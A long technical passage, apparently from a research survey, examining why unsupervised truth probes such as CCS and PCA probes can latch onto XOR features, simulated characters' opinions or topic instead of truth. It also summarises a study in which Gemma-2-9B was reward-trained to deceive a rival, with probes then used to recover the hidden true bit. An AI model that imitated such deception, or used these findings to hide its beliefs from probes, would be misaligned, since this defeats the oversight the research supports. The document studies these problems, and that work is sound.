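Showing that a feature has no use is also hard. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced which parts of the training signal create features that don't help predict the next token. Some of these features help predict later tokens. Others arise because a model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at others. In a model trained on the board game Othello, both effects contributed to how the model encoded squares that didn't affect the next legal move. Rofin and colleagues did not study XORs, but the same effects could also explain Marks's speaker and negation example.

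### How strong XOR features are

For an unsupervised probe, an XOR's strength matters more than its origin. In Marks's data, negation lay along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Probes trained with labels can find such a weak feature because the labels specify which feature to find.

Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, measured this strength directly in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Shu varied two features independently and split the activations into an average, an effect for each feature, and an interaction (the x term above). The interaction's share is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the interaction and the two feature effects.

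| Two features varied | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of two people, such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" | 49% | 82% | 65% |
| One colour and one shape | 0.09% | 1.08% | 0.45% |

These figures come from the output of an attention layer about halfway through each model. In sentences that varied grammatical number, the interaction stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled. The interaction was large when the two features were related, as with two people's colours, where the XOR indicates whether the colours match. It was tiny between unrelated features, which is evidence against the idea that models represent arbitrary XORs prominently.

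An unrelated word such as "Banana" could overwhelm truth because of what contrast pairs remove. Suppose u and v each have length 30, x has length 3 and k has length 1. The interaction's share is 9/(900 + 900 + 9), or 0.5%, which is within the range Shu found for unrelated features. Centring removes u and subtraction removes v, which leaves only x and the shorter k, so an XOR that is negligible in the original activations can be the most salient feature in the differences.

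*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives another reason why XORs may do little harm to ordinary probes. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three active at a time. Almost any logical function of two inputs could be read from the result, but reading an XOR took larger weights. The squared weights on the four groups of neurons added up to about 267 for the XOR, compared with 46 for a single input. Training methods usually penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either would normally end up using the single input. This protection doesn't extend to the differences between paired activations, where the single features are gone and a probe may pick up other XORs instead of truth.

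### What XORs mean for probes trained with labels

Marks also saw a danger for supervised probes. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on Alice's statements, truth and the XOR of truth and speaker divide those statements in the same way, so the labels fit both features equally well. If the two features are equally salient, the probe gives them equal weight. On Bob's statements, the XOR is reversed relative to truth, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. This could happen with any feature that stays constant during training, even though such a feature can't correlate with the labels.

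Shah replied that basic features are probably more salient than their XORs. Suppose the truth vector has length 2 and the XOR vector has length 1. A probe that weights each direction by its length then scores a true statement at 4 + 1 = 5 when Alice speaks and 4 − 1 = 3 when Bob does, so it still classifies Bob's statement correctly, but by a smaller margin. Marks's results fit this, because a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, though transfer from affirmative to negated statements was worse.

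A much more severe failure appears in a deception game from Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip for a rival. The true bit is therefore the XOR of the prescribed answer and the listener's role.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it always deceived the rival, then trained probes to predict the true bit from labeled examples. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so they ranked almost every example the wrong way round. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, which shows that the true bit was still linearly readable. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including rivals. The prompt states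 the bit, so the probes may have detected a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

The reversal did not occur in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. For these models, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. The labels were as ambiguous as before, but the probes were closer to the true bit than to the prescribed answer.

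For supervised probes, the remedy is to vary the second feature in the training data. Marks worried that this would not scale. A researcher can list a few likely distractors, such as what a particular character believes, and design the data around them, but can't do this for every logical combination of features. Shah expected most of those combinations to be too weak to matter.

Shah predicted that a probe trained to tell "true banana" from "false banana" would also work on "true shed" and "false shed". But centring the data first to remove the difference between "true" and "false" would leave the probe with only the XOR to use, and Shah expected it would then get nearly every "shed" example wrong. Shah liked contrast pairs and linear probes but preferred to train the probes with labels, seeing no strong reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better.

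## What the training loss can and cannot single out

A random word satisfied the CCS loss as well as truth did. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits the loss equally well. If the loss doesn't single out truth, something else must explain why CCS often finds it.

### Two theorems about the loss

A yes-or-no feature of the questions is any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. The rule could be "the right answer is Yes", "the question mentions an animal" or the result of a coin flip. The first theorem concerns the probe

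p(Yes) = h(q) and p(No) = 1 − h(q)

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its prediction for each question q is h(q). For example, h(q) could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Right answer | h | p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency | Confidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Yes |
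| Are sharks mammals? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Yes |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 | No |

The probe gets only the cat question right, but its loss is zero. The general proof is the same calculation with h in place of the numbers:

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

prediction = [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h

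The confidence term is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is always 0. There are 2³ = 8 ways to sort three questions into "Yes" and "No", and each has a probe with zero loss. For 100 questions there are about 10³⁰ ways, only one of which is correct.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect probes. Let p be any probe, let f(q) be its prediction written as 1 or 0, and let g be any other rule. Where f and g agree on a question, leave both probabilities as they are. Where they disagree, subtract each probability from 1. In symbols, the new probe is

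p′(text) = p(text) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

The symbol ⊕ extends XOR to numbers between 0 and 1. The new probe predicts g for every question and has exactly the same loss as the old one.

For example, suppose a probe gives the cat question p(Yes) = 0.95 and p(No) = 0.10, and g assigns "No" to it. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.05 and 0.90, which reverses the prediction. Their sum changes from 1.05 to 0.95, so the consistency term stays at 0.0025. The theorem's symmetric confidence term squares the distance from the most extreme probability to 0 or 1, and that distance is 0.05 before and after. With the original confidence term the loss would change, but swapping the two probabilities instead would keep it the same and also reverse the prediction.

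The second theorem means that a probe for any other feature could match a given probe's loss, so a low loss alone is not evidence that the probe has found truth.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist as rules that assign probabilities to texts, but not that a linear probe can implement every such rule or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

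Requiring a probe to be linear rules out very little when the training set is small. A linear probe has one weight per dimension, and each training text imposes one condition on those weights. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, while 1,000 contrast pairs contain only 2,000 texts. Unless some of the original activations are weighted sums of others, a linear probe can reproduce any division of the 1,000 questions that puts at least one on each side, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the division were made by coin flips, the probe would do no better than chance on new questions.

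The inductive bias of the method, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others, determines which of the many probes that fit is found. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that the success of CCS "becomes an empirical claim about inductive biases". A similar result applies to disentanglement, which is the attempt to learn the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape and colour of objects in pictures. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that this is impossible without supervision unless the model and the data have inductive biases.

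For CCS, these biases include the pull towards salient features and the random starting weights.

The wording of the prompt also changes which features are salient. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. Accuracy was poor with their default prompt, which gave a question and a candidate answer and asked whether the answer was true. It improved, especially for the PCA probe and k-means, when they added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic in two other models. Someone without labels could not tell which prompt had worked better.

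### Why CCS and the PCA probe behave alike

The PCA probe looks for salience directly, but the variance it maximises has parts that resemble confidence and consistency. After centring by answer, the positions a and b of a pair's two texts along a direction each average zero, so the variance of their difference simplifies to

Var(a − b) = [E(a²) + E(b²)] − 2E(ab)

where E stands for the average over all questions. The part in brackets is the confidence part, and −2E(ab) is the consistency part. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this expansion to explain why CCS favours salient differences. If the two texts of a pair lie at nearly the same point, a probe can't give them opposite probabilities.

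The table applies the formula to four directions. The first two have the same strengths as in the "Banana" example.

| Direction | Positions of the two texts | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1, or −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| XOR of random word and answer word | 3 and −3, or −3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Topic shared by both texts | both 3 or both −3 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
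| Feature that varies independently in each text | each 3 or −3 at random | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Both methods ignore the topic, and both tend to rank the XOR feature above truth. The PCA probe also ranks the direction in the last row above truth, because its variance is higher. CCS does not, because in half of the pairs both texts lie on the same side, so the probe labels both answers true or both false, which makes the loss high.

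Directions of this last kind seem to have mattered little in the original experiments. In 2023 Scott Emmons pointed out that the PCA probe had an average accuracy of 69.2%, about 97% of the 71.2% that CCS reached in the version of the results Emmons used. A third method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for a direction that separates the pair differences into two clumps, reached 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Emmons concluded that almost all of the performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss. The small gap between CCS and the PCA probe might also have another cause, since CCS learns a constant that shifts the boundary between "Yes" and "No", while the PCA probe always splits at zero.

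The percentages make the methods look slightly closer than they are. Every method gets at least 50% because the researchers keep the better of the two signs. The PCA probe gained 19.2 points over 50% and CCS gained 21.2, so the PCA probe achieved 91% of CCS's gain. That share rises to 95% if we use the 70.1% accuracy that Burns and colleagues report for the PCA probe in a later version. The averages also leave out T0, where the PCA probe reached only 65.3%, against 77.6% for CCS and 79.0% for the clump-seeking method. Like the PCA probe, the clump-seeking method doesn't use the CCS loss, so its result still supports Emmons's main point.

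Two methods with similar average accuracy could still give different answers, so Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and the PCA probe agreed on a question. They compared this with the agreement expected if the two made mistakes independently, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% for two methods that are each 80% accurate. The actual agreement, averaged over ten CCS runs, was higher in every case they tested. They take this as support for Emmons's view, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

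Schouten and Bloem trained CCS and PCA probes on Llama-2-7B, using the activation at either the answer word or the full stop after it. At the answer word, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy on the simpler datasets. At the full stop, the PCA probe fell to near chance on three datasets that CCS still classified well.

| Dataset, read at the full stop | CCS (median) | PCA probe | Best of the next four components | Consistency part alone |
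|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |

The truth direction was still among the principal components of the differences, but it came second or fourth instead of first. Schouten and Bloem suspect that the first component was a direction with high variance overall, like the one in the last row of the previous table. The final column shows their method, which looks for the direction in which the variance of the pair differences most exceeds the variance of the texts. Subtracting the variance of the texts cancels the confidence part and leaves only −2E(ab), and this was enough to recover the truth direction.

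So the consistency requirement can help, contrary to the strongest reading of Emmons's result. But it can't exclude an XOR feature, because the two texts of a pair always have opposite values for that feature, just as they do for truth.

### Roger's tests of CCS

In 2023, Fabien Roger ran experiments on the probes CCS finds, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J and only those datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. Some of the results favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, which suggests that it had found something the datasets share. Where CCS was accurate, training from different starting weights also produced roughly similar directions.

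Roger also measured the accuracy of probes without any training, which is where the random-probe baseline comes from. On some easy datasets, random probes averaged about 75%. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues later found a lower average for random probes, which supports his doubt, but CCS beat that average by only 7 points. How much training helps therefore depends heavily on the data, and can only be measured by comparison with the random-probe baseline.

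Another test measured the loss on questions the probe had not seen in training. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.20. The trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this. They often assigned a very high probability to both answers to a question, or a very low probability to both. They could still be accurate, because the prediction depends only on which of the two texts scores higher. If the right answer is "Yes" and the probe gives p(Yes) = 0.9 and p(No) = 0.8, the loss is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13, but the probe still correctly predicts "Yes", with a score of 0.55.

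Burns thought a probe's consistency on new questions mattered less than its accuracy. CCS needs no labels, so a researcher can train it on the questions that need answers. This is reasonable if the aim is only to classify those questions. But the argument for CCS was that truth is consistent, so searching for consistency should lead to truth. If a probe is accurate on new questions without being consistent on them, its accuracy must come from something other than consistency.

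Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer also made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, but it didn't affect probes trained with labels. The phrase reduced CCS's accuracy less eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token, and that truth may matter more for that prediction right after an answer than after an unrelated phrase.

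### Twenty probes and one direction

Roger then tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only one that works. After training one probe, Roger trained a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes trained on all the datasets. On UnifiedQA, for example, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second.

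Roger concluded that identifying a model's beliefs could take a lot of extra information. Combinations of these probes often work well too. If a combination can include or leave out each of the 20 directions, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, and choosing one takes 20 yes-or-no answers (20 bits).

A further experiment seemed to point the other way. Roger subtracted the average activation of the false texts from that of the true texts and removed the resulting direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. Removing the direction CCS had found, however, hardly lowered accuracy.

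A small example shows how 20 directions can each separate true texts from false ones, even though removing a single direction makes them all fail. Suppose the true texts lie around (1, 1) and the false texts around (−1, −1), with random scatter. A probe that uses only the first number separates them, and so does a probe that uses only the second. These probes are perpendicular, but both detect the same shift from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Removing the first number leaves the second, so accuracy stays high. Removing the direction (1, 1) puts both groups around the same point, and no linear probe can then tell them apart.

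Burns gave much the same interpretation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries can separate two well-separated groups of points, and all of them may sort the examples identically. In that case the 20 probes are one feature for practical purposes, so it doesn't matter which one is used. Burns also took the removal experiment as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature.

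The removal experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the example above, the first number could encode whether a text is true and the second whether most people believe it. On easy questions both numbers would shift in the same way, and removing the direction (1, 1) would still reduce accuracy to chance, provided the scatter is roughly symmetrical and equal in the two numbers. One reader of Roger's results simulated data with two separate predictive features and got this outcome. Roger agreed that the effect isn't specific to language models, but noted that some datasets stay partly separable after the removal.

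Comparing the 20 probes' answers on examples where truth and a likely rival, such as common belief, disagree would show whether the probes found one feature or several. The datasets Roger used are poorly suited to this because people know the answers, so truth and common belief almost always coincide.

### How many features behave like truth

Burns argued in late 2022 that a model might represent several truth-like features, but only a few. A model that predicts human text benefits from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true. It would gain little from working out whether Bill Gates would think each statement true, unless the prompt mentions him. If there are only a few truth-like features, a researcher could list them by searching for one after another. Burns expected the final choice between them to need about one to three bits, and thought that even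 ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

Burns also suggested a way to choose between these features without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for what people would say should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for what a very capable model believes should give one near 0% or 100%. The proposal is mainly about future models, because Burns suspected that current ones may represent only something like what a person would say is true.

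Farquhar and colleagues disagree that few features would be about as consistent as the model's own beliefs. Models can represent many features, and tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in superstitions helps them predict internet text, which reflects those beliefs. Each set of beliefs would be about that consistent, since someone who accepts a statement usually rejects its negation. More consistency requirements would therefore not exclude these beliefs.

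In their post, Farquhar and colleagues extend this to the test with unanswerable questions. A very capable model could also simulate other very capable agents, and the features for those agents' beliefs would yield answers just as confident as the model's own on questions humans can't answer. Farquhar and colleagues also question whether a model's own beliefs would be fully consistent, because keeping probabilities even approximately consistent across many connected statements takes an enormous amount of computation.

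Their attempt to demonstrate the problem failed. They built a dataset of statements associated with political positions and mistaken beliefs, and looked for CCS probes that matched those beliefs. The probes were mostly inaccurate and inconsistent. Chinchilla may have been too weak to pick up the pattern, or the experiment may have had a bug. Most of the team remained 90–95% confident in the hypothesis, while one member's confidence fell somewhat, to 75%. They did get probes to match the opinion of a character called Alice, but only by writing that opinion into the prompt.

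The claim that few features satisfy the consistency structure of truth is hard to defend. A random word, which isn't anyone's belief, passed the test because its effect on the activations depended on the answer word. Any feature with such an effect will pass. Still, only a few of these features may be salient on a given dataset, which would be enough for Burns's plan of listing the candidates and choosing between them.

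The plan nearly works on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. CCS averaged 59% accuracy there at the answer word. Schouten and Bloem ranked directions by how strongly the two texts of a pair were opposed along them, and two directions stood out. They read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first and found that it tracked whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant or unpleasant. It separated, for example, "I smiled at him" from "I confronted him". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. One bit of information would have been enough to choose it over the first. On SNLI, a dataset of inferences between sentences, no small set of directions stood out, and the accuracy of individual CCS runs ranged from 49% to 90%.

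The missing bit has to come from outside the training loss. On COPA, it came from reading the examples and checking the labels. On questions too hard for people to label, it might come from easier questions with known answers, an approach Anthropic later tested.

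## A character's opinion and the topic of the question

A researcher who reads a few of the texts can see that a probe has sorted them by "Banana" and discard the probe. A probe that tracks a character's opinion is harder to detect, because its answers make sense and are often right. Real texts also have speakers and topics much more often than stray words at the end.

### Alice's opinion of a film

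Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, Alice's opinion ("Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative"), the question "What do you think?", and an answer ("I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative"). The two texts of a contrast pair differed only in the last word. The researchers assigned Alice's opinion at random, so a probe that tracks her opinion classifies about half of the reviews correctly.

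CCS, the PCA probe and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did badly on the sentiment of the review. The CCS seeds had split into two groups with "Banana" and "Shed", but they did not split here. A plot of the activations showed two large clusters, one for each opinion, with smaller groups inside each for the review's sentiment. The activations therefore still encoded the sentiment, but less saliently than Alice's opinion. Probes at the other layers of Chinchilla had the same problem, and the results were similar on BoolQ, on DBpedia and in T5-11B.

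Both texts of a pair contain the same sentence about Alice, so her opinion alone can't separate them. The two texts differ in whether the answer agrees with her opinion. For a positive review, there are four possible texts.

| Alice's opinion | Answer | Agrees with Alice? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | yes |
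| negative | negative | yes | no |

In every pair, one text agrees with Alice and the other doesn't, so agreement fits the CCS loss as well as truth does. Agreement is an XOR feature, like the one that made the probe pick up "Banana", but it is more useful to a model because whether a speaker agrees with an expert affects what the speaker is likely to say next. Shu's measurements also suggest that agreement should be more salient than the XOR of "Banana" and an answer word, since the interaction was large for two people's colours and tiny for unrelated features.

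The probe may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simpler explanation fits their results equally well. The probe may only check whether Alice's opinion and the answer use the same word, "positive" or "negative". Expressing the opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", could distinguish the two explanations, but every sentence about Alice's opinion in the experiment contained the answer word itself. In the DBpedia version, for example, Alice thinks it is "choice 1" and the text ends in "choice 1".

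The researchers varied the number of sentences about Alice's opinion from zero to seven. One sentence was enough for the probes to pick up her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, such as "She is sure you also think it is positive" and "She says it's clearly positive". Even with five, the CCS seeds still split into groups. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. The test doesn't show whether the probe detects Alice's opinion or just the repeated word, because each added sentence makes her more emphatic and also repeats the sentiment word.

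Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect when they repeated the experiment on six newer models, all much smaller than Chinchilla. On Mistral-7B with ordinary centring by answer, the PCA probe still classified 68% of the reviews correctly and CCS 56%, compared with a supervised ceiling of 85%. Most of the CCS probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion, so many apparently found neither feature. In the other models, the opinion often did interfere with the probes, though less than in Chinchilla.

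### An opinion the model has to work out

Farquhar and colleagues designed a second test to rule out a simple match between words. In this test, Alice never states an opinion on the question. The texts come from DBpedia, a dataset in which each text belongs to one of fourteen categories, such as company, animal or film. The prompt offers the right category and a random wrong one as choices 1 and 2.

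Before the question, the prompt shows Alice answering three examples. In the ordinary version, all three answers are right. In the modified version, Alice correctly says that a text about a record is about an album, but gives the wrong answer for two companies. The prompt says that Alice is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". These examples are the same for every question, so they can't separate the questions into two groups. To predict Alice's answer to a new question, the model has to recognise whether the text is about a company and then apply Alice's rule of avoiding that word.

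| Topic of the text | Right answer | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company | choice 1 | choice 2 |
| Company | choice 2 | choice 1 |
| Any other topic | choice 1 | choice 1 |
| Any other topic | choice 2 | choice 2 |

Half of the texts were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other half, so a probe that had learned Alice's answers would be accurate on other topics and wrong on companies.

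In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes showed this pattern. These probes were consistently wrong about companies, while CCS remained accurate on everything else. A probe that had failed to learn about companies would have been at chance on them. This is better evidence than the film reviews that a probe can pick up a simulated character's answers.

The PCA probe and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies despite the distractor. Farquhar and colleagues still regard both methods as sensitive to it, because the modified prompt made the split between companies and other topics more pronounced in a plot of the activations. The clearer split shows a risk, but it did not change the answers much in this test.

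Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the result on three models. On Mistral-7B with the anti-capitalist prompt, the PCA probe scored 100% on both companies and other topics. Most CCS probes were accurate too. A few scored at chance on companies, but none scored close to 0%, the score expected from a probe that had learned Alice's answers.

Their preferred explanation is that Mistral-7B, which has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, may be too small to represent Alice's rule as clearly. However, the rule strongly affected the models' own answers. The table gives the percentage of correct zero-shot answers.

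| Model | Companies, ordinary prompt | Companies, anti-capitalist prompt | Other topics, ordinary prompt | Other topics, anti-capitalist prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer for five companies out of six, as Alice would. The prompt also disrupted Mistral-7B's and Llama-3-8B's answers on other topics, so some of their errors did not come from following the rule. Phi-2 changed its answers mainly on companies. A model can therefore be large enough to imitate Alice even when the imitation is not the most salient difference between the two texts of a pair. The teams also probed at different depths, with Farquhar and colleagues using an earlier layer, 30 of Chinchilla's 80, and Laurito and colleagues using one three-quarters of the way through Mistral-7B.

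The failed replication is good news for someone who wants a truth probe, because a probe trained without labels recovered the right answers from Mistral-7B's activations even though the model answered most company questions wrongly.

### How topic gets in when nobody plants it

On T5-11B, topic affected the probes even with the ordinary prompt, in which Alice is always right. CCS did well on companies but classified only about 60% of the other texts correctly. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

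A short calculation supports this. For a text on another topic, the wrong choice is "company" in one case out of 13. A probe that can only rule out "company" gets those cases right and guesses the rest, so its expected accuracy is 1/13 + (12/13)/2, or about 54%. The dataset probably contributed, because half of its texts were about companies, so telling companies from everything else mattered for far more questions than telling films from animals, for example. A user who saw only the average accuracy would not know that the probe had learned a single category.

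The probe can also separate questions by topic alone, regardless of which answer is right, if the effect of the answer word depends on the topic. Suppose that along one direction, the "Yes" text lies 10 units beyond the "No" text for maths questions but only 4 units beyond it for political ones. If the two topics are equally common, the average difference is 7. Centring by answer subtracts this average, leaving 3 for every maths question and −3 for every political question. If truth leaves a difference of 2 or −2 along another direction, the variance is 9 for topic and 4 for truth, so the PCA probe sorts the questions by topic.

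The variance also depends on how common each topic is, and mixing two sources in equal parts is the worst case. If only one question in ten is political, the average difference is 9.4, and centring leaves 0.6 for maths and −5.4 for politics. The variance then falls to 3.24, slightly below that of truth.

Canavan and colleagues ran into this problem while studying overconfidence. They mixed solutions to GSM8K maths problems with political claims that are not objectively right or wrong, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Each text was a question followed by a claim. They wanted a probe for Llama 3.1 70B that would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low and political claims in between.

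They used AUROC to score the ranking of the maths solutions. A second measure, relative confidence, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the maths scores. If G stands for the maths scores and P for the political scores, with averages μ(G) and μ(P), then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ(G) − μ(P))²]

The last term in the denominator is large when a method separates maths from politics. Three made-up cases show how the measure behaves.

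| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| variance 1, average 0 | all exactly 0 | 100% |
| variance 1, average 0 | variance 1, average 0 | 50% |
| variance 1, average 0 | variance 1, average 6 | 5% |

Neither the unsupervised methods nor those trained on easy labelled questions reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. CCS behaved as in the bottom row and separated the examples by the dataset they came from. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the very poor results of some unsupervised methods to this separation. Other methods treated political claims as ordinary facts. One of them, which repeatedly prompts the model with labels from its own earlier answers, ended up marking every liberal claim as correct.

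The researchers acknowledge that a mixture of school maths and politics is unrealistic. It is also easy to correct for by centring the two sources separately, as with "Banana" and "Shed". Cases where nobody has noticed the groups are harder. Unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data in a more realistic test, which used sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as the length of the answer.

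### Professor Smith and the wording of the prompt

A prompt can affect a probe even when it doesn't split the questions into groups. In the TruthfulQA experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the same text to every question, so the text could not act as a distractor the way "Banana" or Alice's opinion did.

Besides the default prompt, the experiment tested two prompts that tell the model to read questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt addresses this instruction to a Professor Smith. It came from the original TruthfulQA paper, where it improved the answers that models wrote. The "literal" prompt leaves out the professor, to check whether naming a character made the difference. Both prompts raised accuracy on Chinchilla, so the improvement did not depend on naming a character.

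Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B. They considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on that dataset varied too much to support a conclusion. They therefore relied on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
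| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA probe | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| The model's own zero-shot answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

With either of the longer prompts, the PCA probe came within two points of the ceiling. Laurito and colleagues think the prompt changed the quality of the knowledge the model was simulating. The top row suggests a simpler explanation, that the default prompt made the right answers less salient. The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the default prompt had not hidden those answers. The model's own answers also did not improve, though they might have if the instructions had put the model into a more knowledgeable role.

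A user without labels still can't tell which prompt to trust. A more careful-sounding prompt made Mistral-7B's own answers worse, even though choosing one is a reasonable guess.

### The model's knowledge and a character's

These experiments raise the question of whose knowledge a probe detects. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean whatever in a model's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions. The model's knowledge and a character's usually agree on easy questions, as truth and common belief do in Roger's datasets, so a test has to use questions on which they differ.

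The distinction may not apply to a model like Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text. Such a model may have no opinion of its own beyond its estimates of what various writers would say. At best, a probe would then track what the best-informed of those writers would say.

Mallen and colleagues set out three possibilities for how a model might store what different characters know:

- The model represents a character's knowledge only when that character is present. A probe could then not recover the truth while the model was imitating someone who is wrong.
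- The model represents each character's knowledge in every context, so the truthful character's answers are always available.
- The model always represents the truth, or the view of some typical character, and adjusts its output to fit whoever is speaking.

A truth probe could work in the second case, and in the third if the central view is usually accurate.

### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

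To find out, the team trained the "quirky" models that EleutherAI also used to test VINC-S. These models are truthful for "Alice" but not for "Bob". The team fine-tuned eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks, which made 96 models.

Bob follows rules that are wrong but not absurd. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For product reviews, he looks for positive words and ignores the context. When asked for a region's capital, he picks its largest city. Alice and Bob therefore agree on some questions and disagree on others, and the researchers know each character's answer to every question.

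In the hardest test, which EleutherAI also used, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They reported how well a probe identified the truth as a percentage of the gap between two reference probes. A score of 0% matches a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (an average AUROC of 0.53), and 100% matches a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's texts (0.87).

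| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA probe | 54% | 36% |

In the middle layers, all of the probes in the first column still tracked the right answer fairly well while the model was giving Bob's. When the training and test questions were equally hard, so that only the name changed, the labelled probe recovered 89% of the gap and the two unsupervised probes recovered 66% each. A probe trained with correct labels and tested on Bob's texts also identified the truth nearly as well as one trained and tested on Alice's. These results count against the first possibility, at least for these models. In later layers, probes trained with labels sometimes switched to Bob's answers.

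CCS and the PCA probe rarely switched. Their performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones, more so than for the labelled probes. This is useful because a researcher can check answers to easy questions. But the unsupervised probes were often weak on the easy questions.

The unsupervised results relied partly on labels. The researchers used labels to set each probe's sign and to choose the layer, which was the earliest one where a probe's AUROC on labelled examples came close to its best. Most importantly, limiting the training set to Alice's easy questions requires knowing which questions people can check and when the model is answering truthfully. Without that selection, CCS lost 39 points and the PCA probe 18, even though correct answers still determined the sign. Using the labels to train the probe as well added another 21 points. Mallen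 and colleagues conclude that CCS and the PCA probe "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

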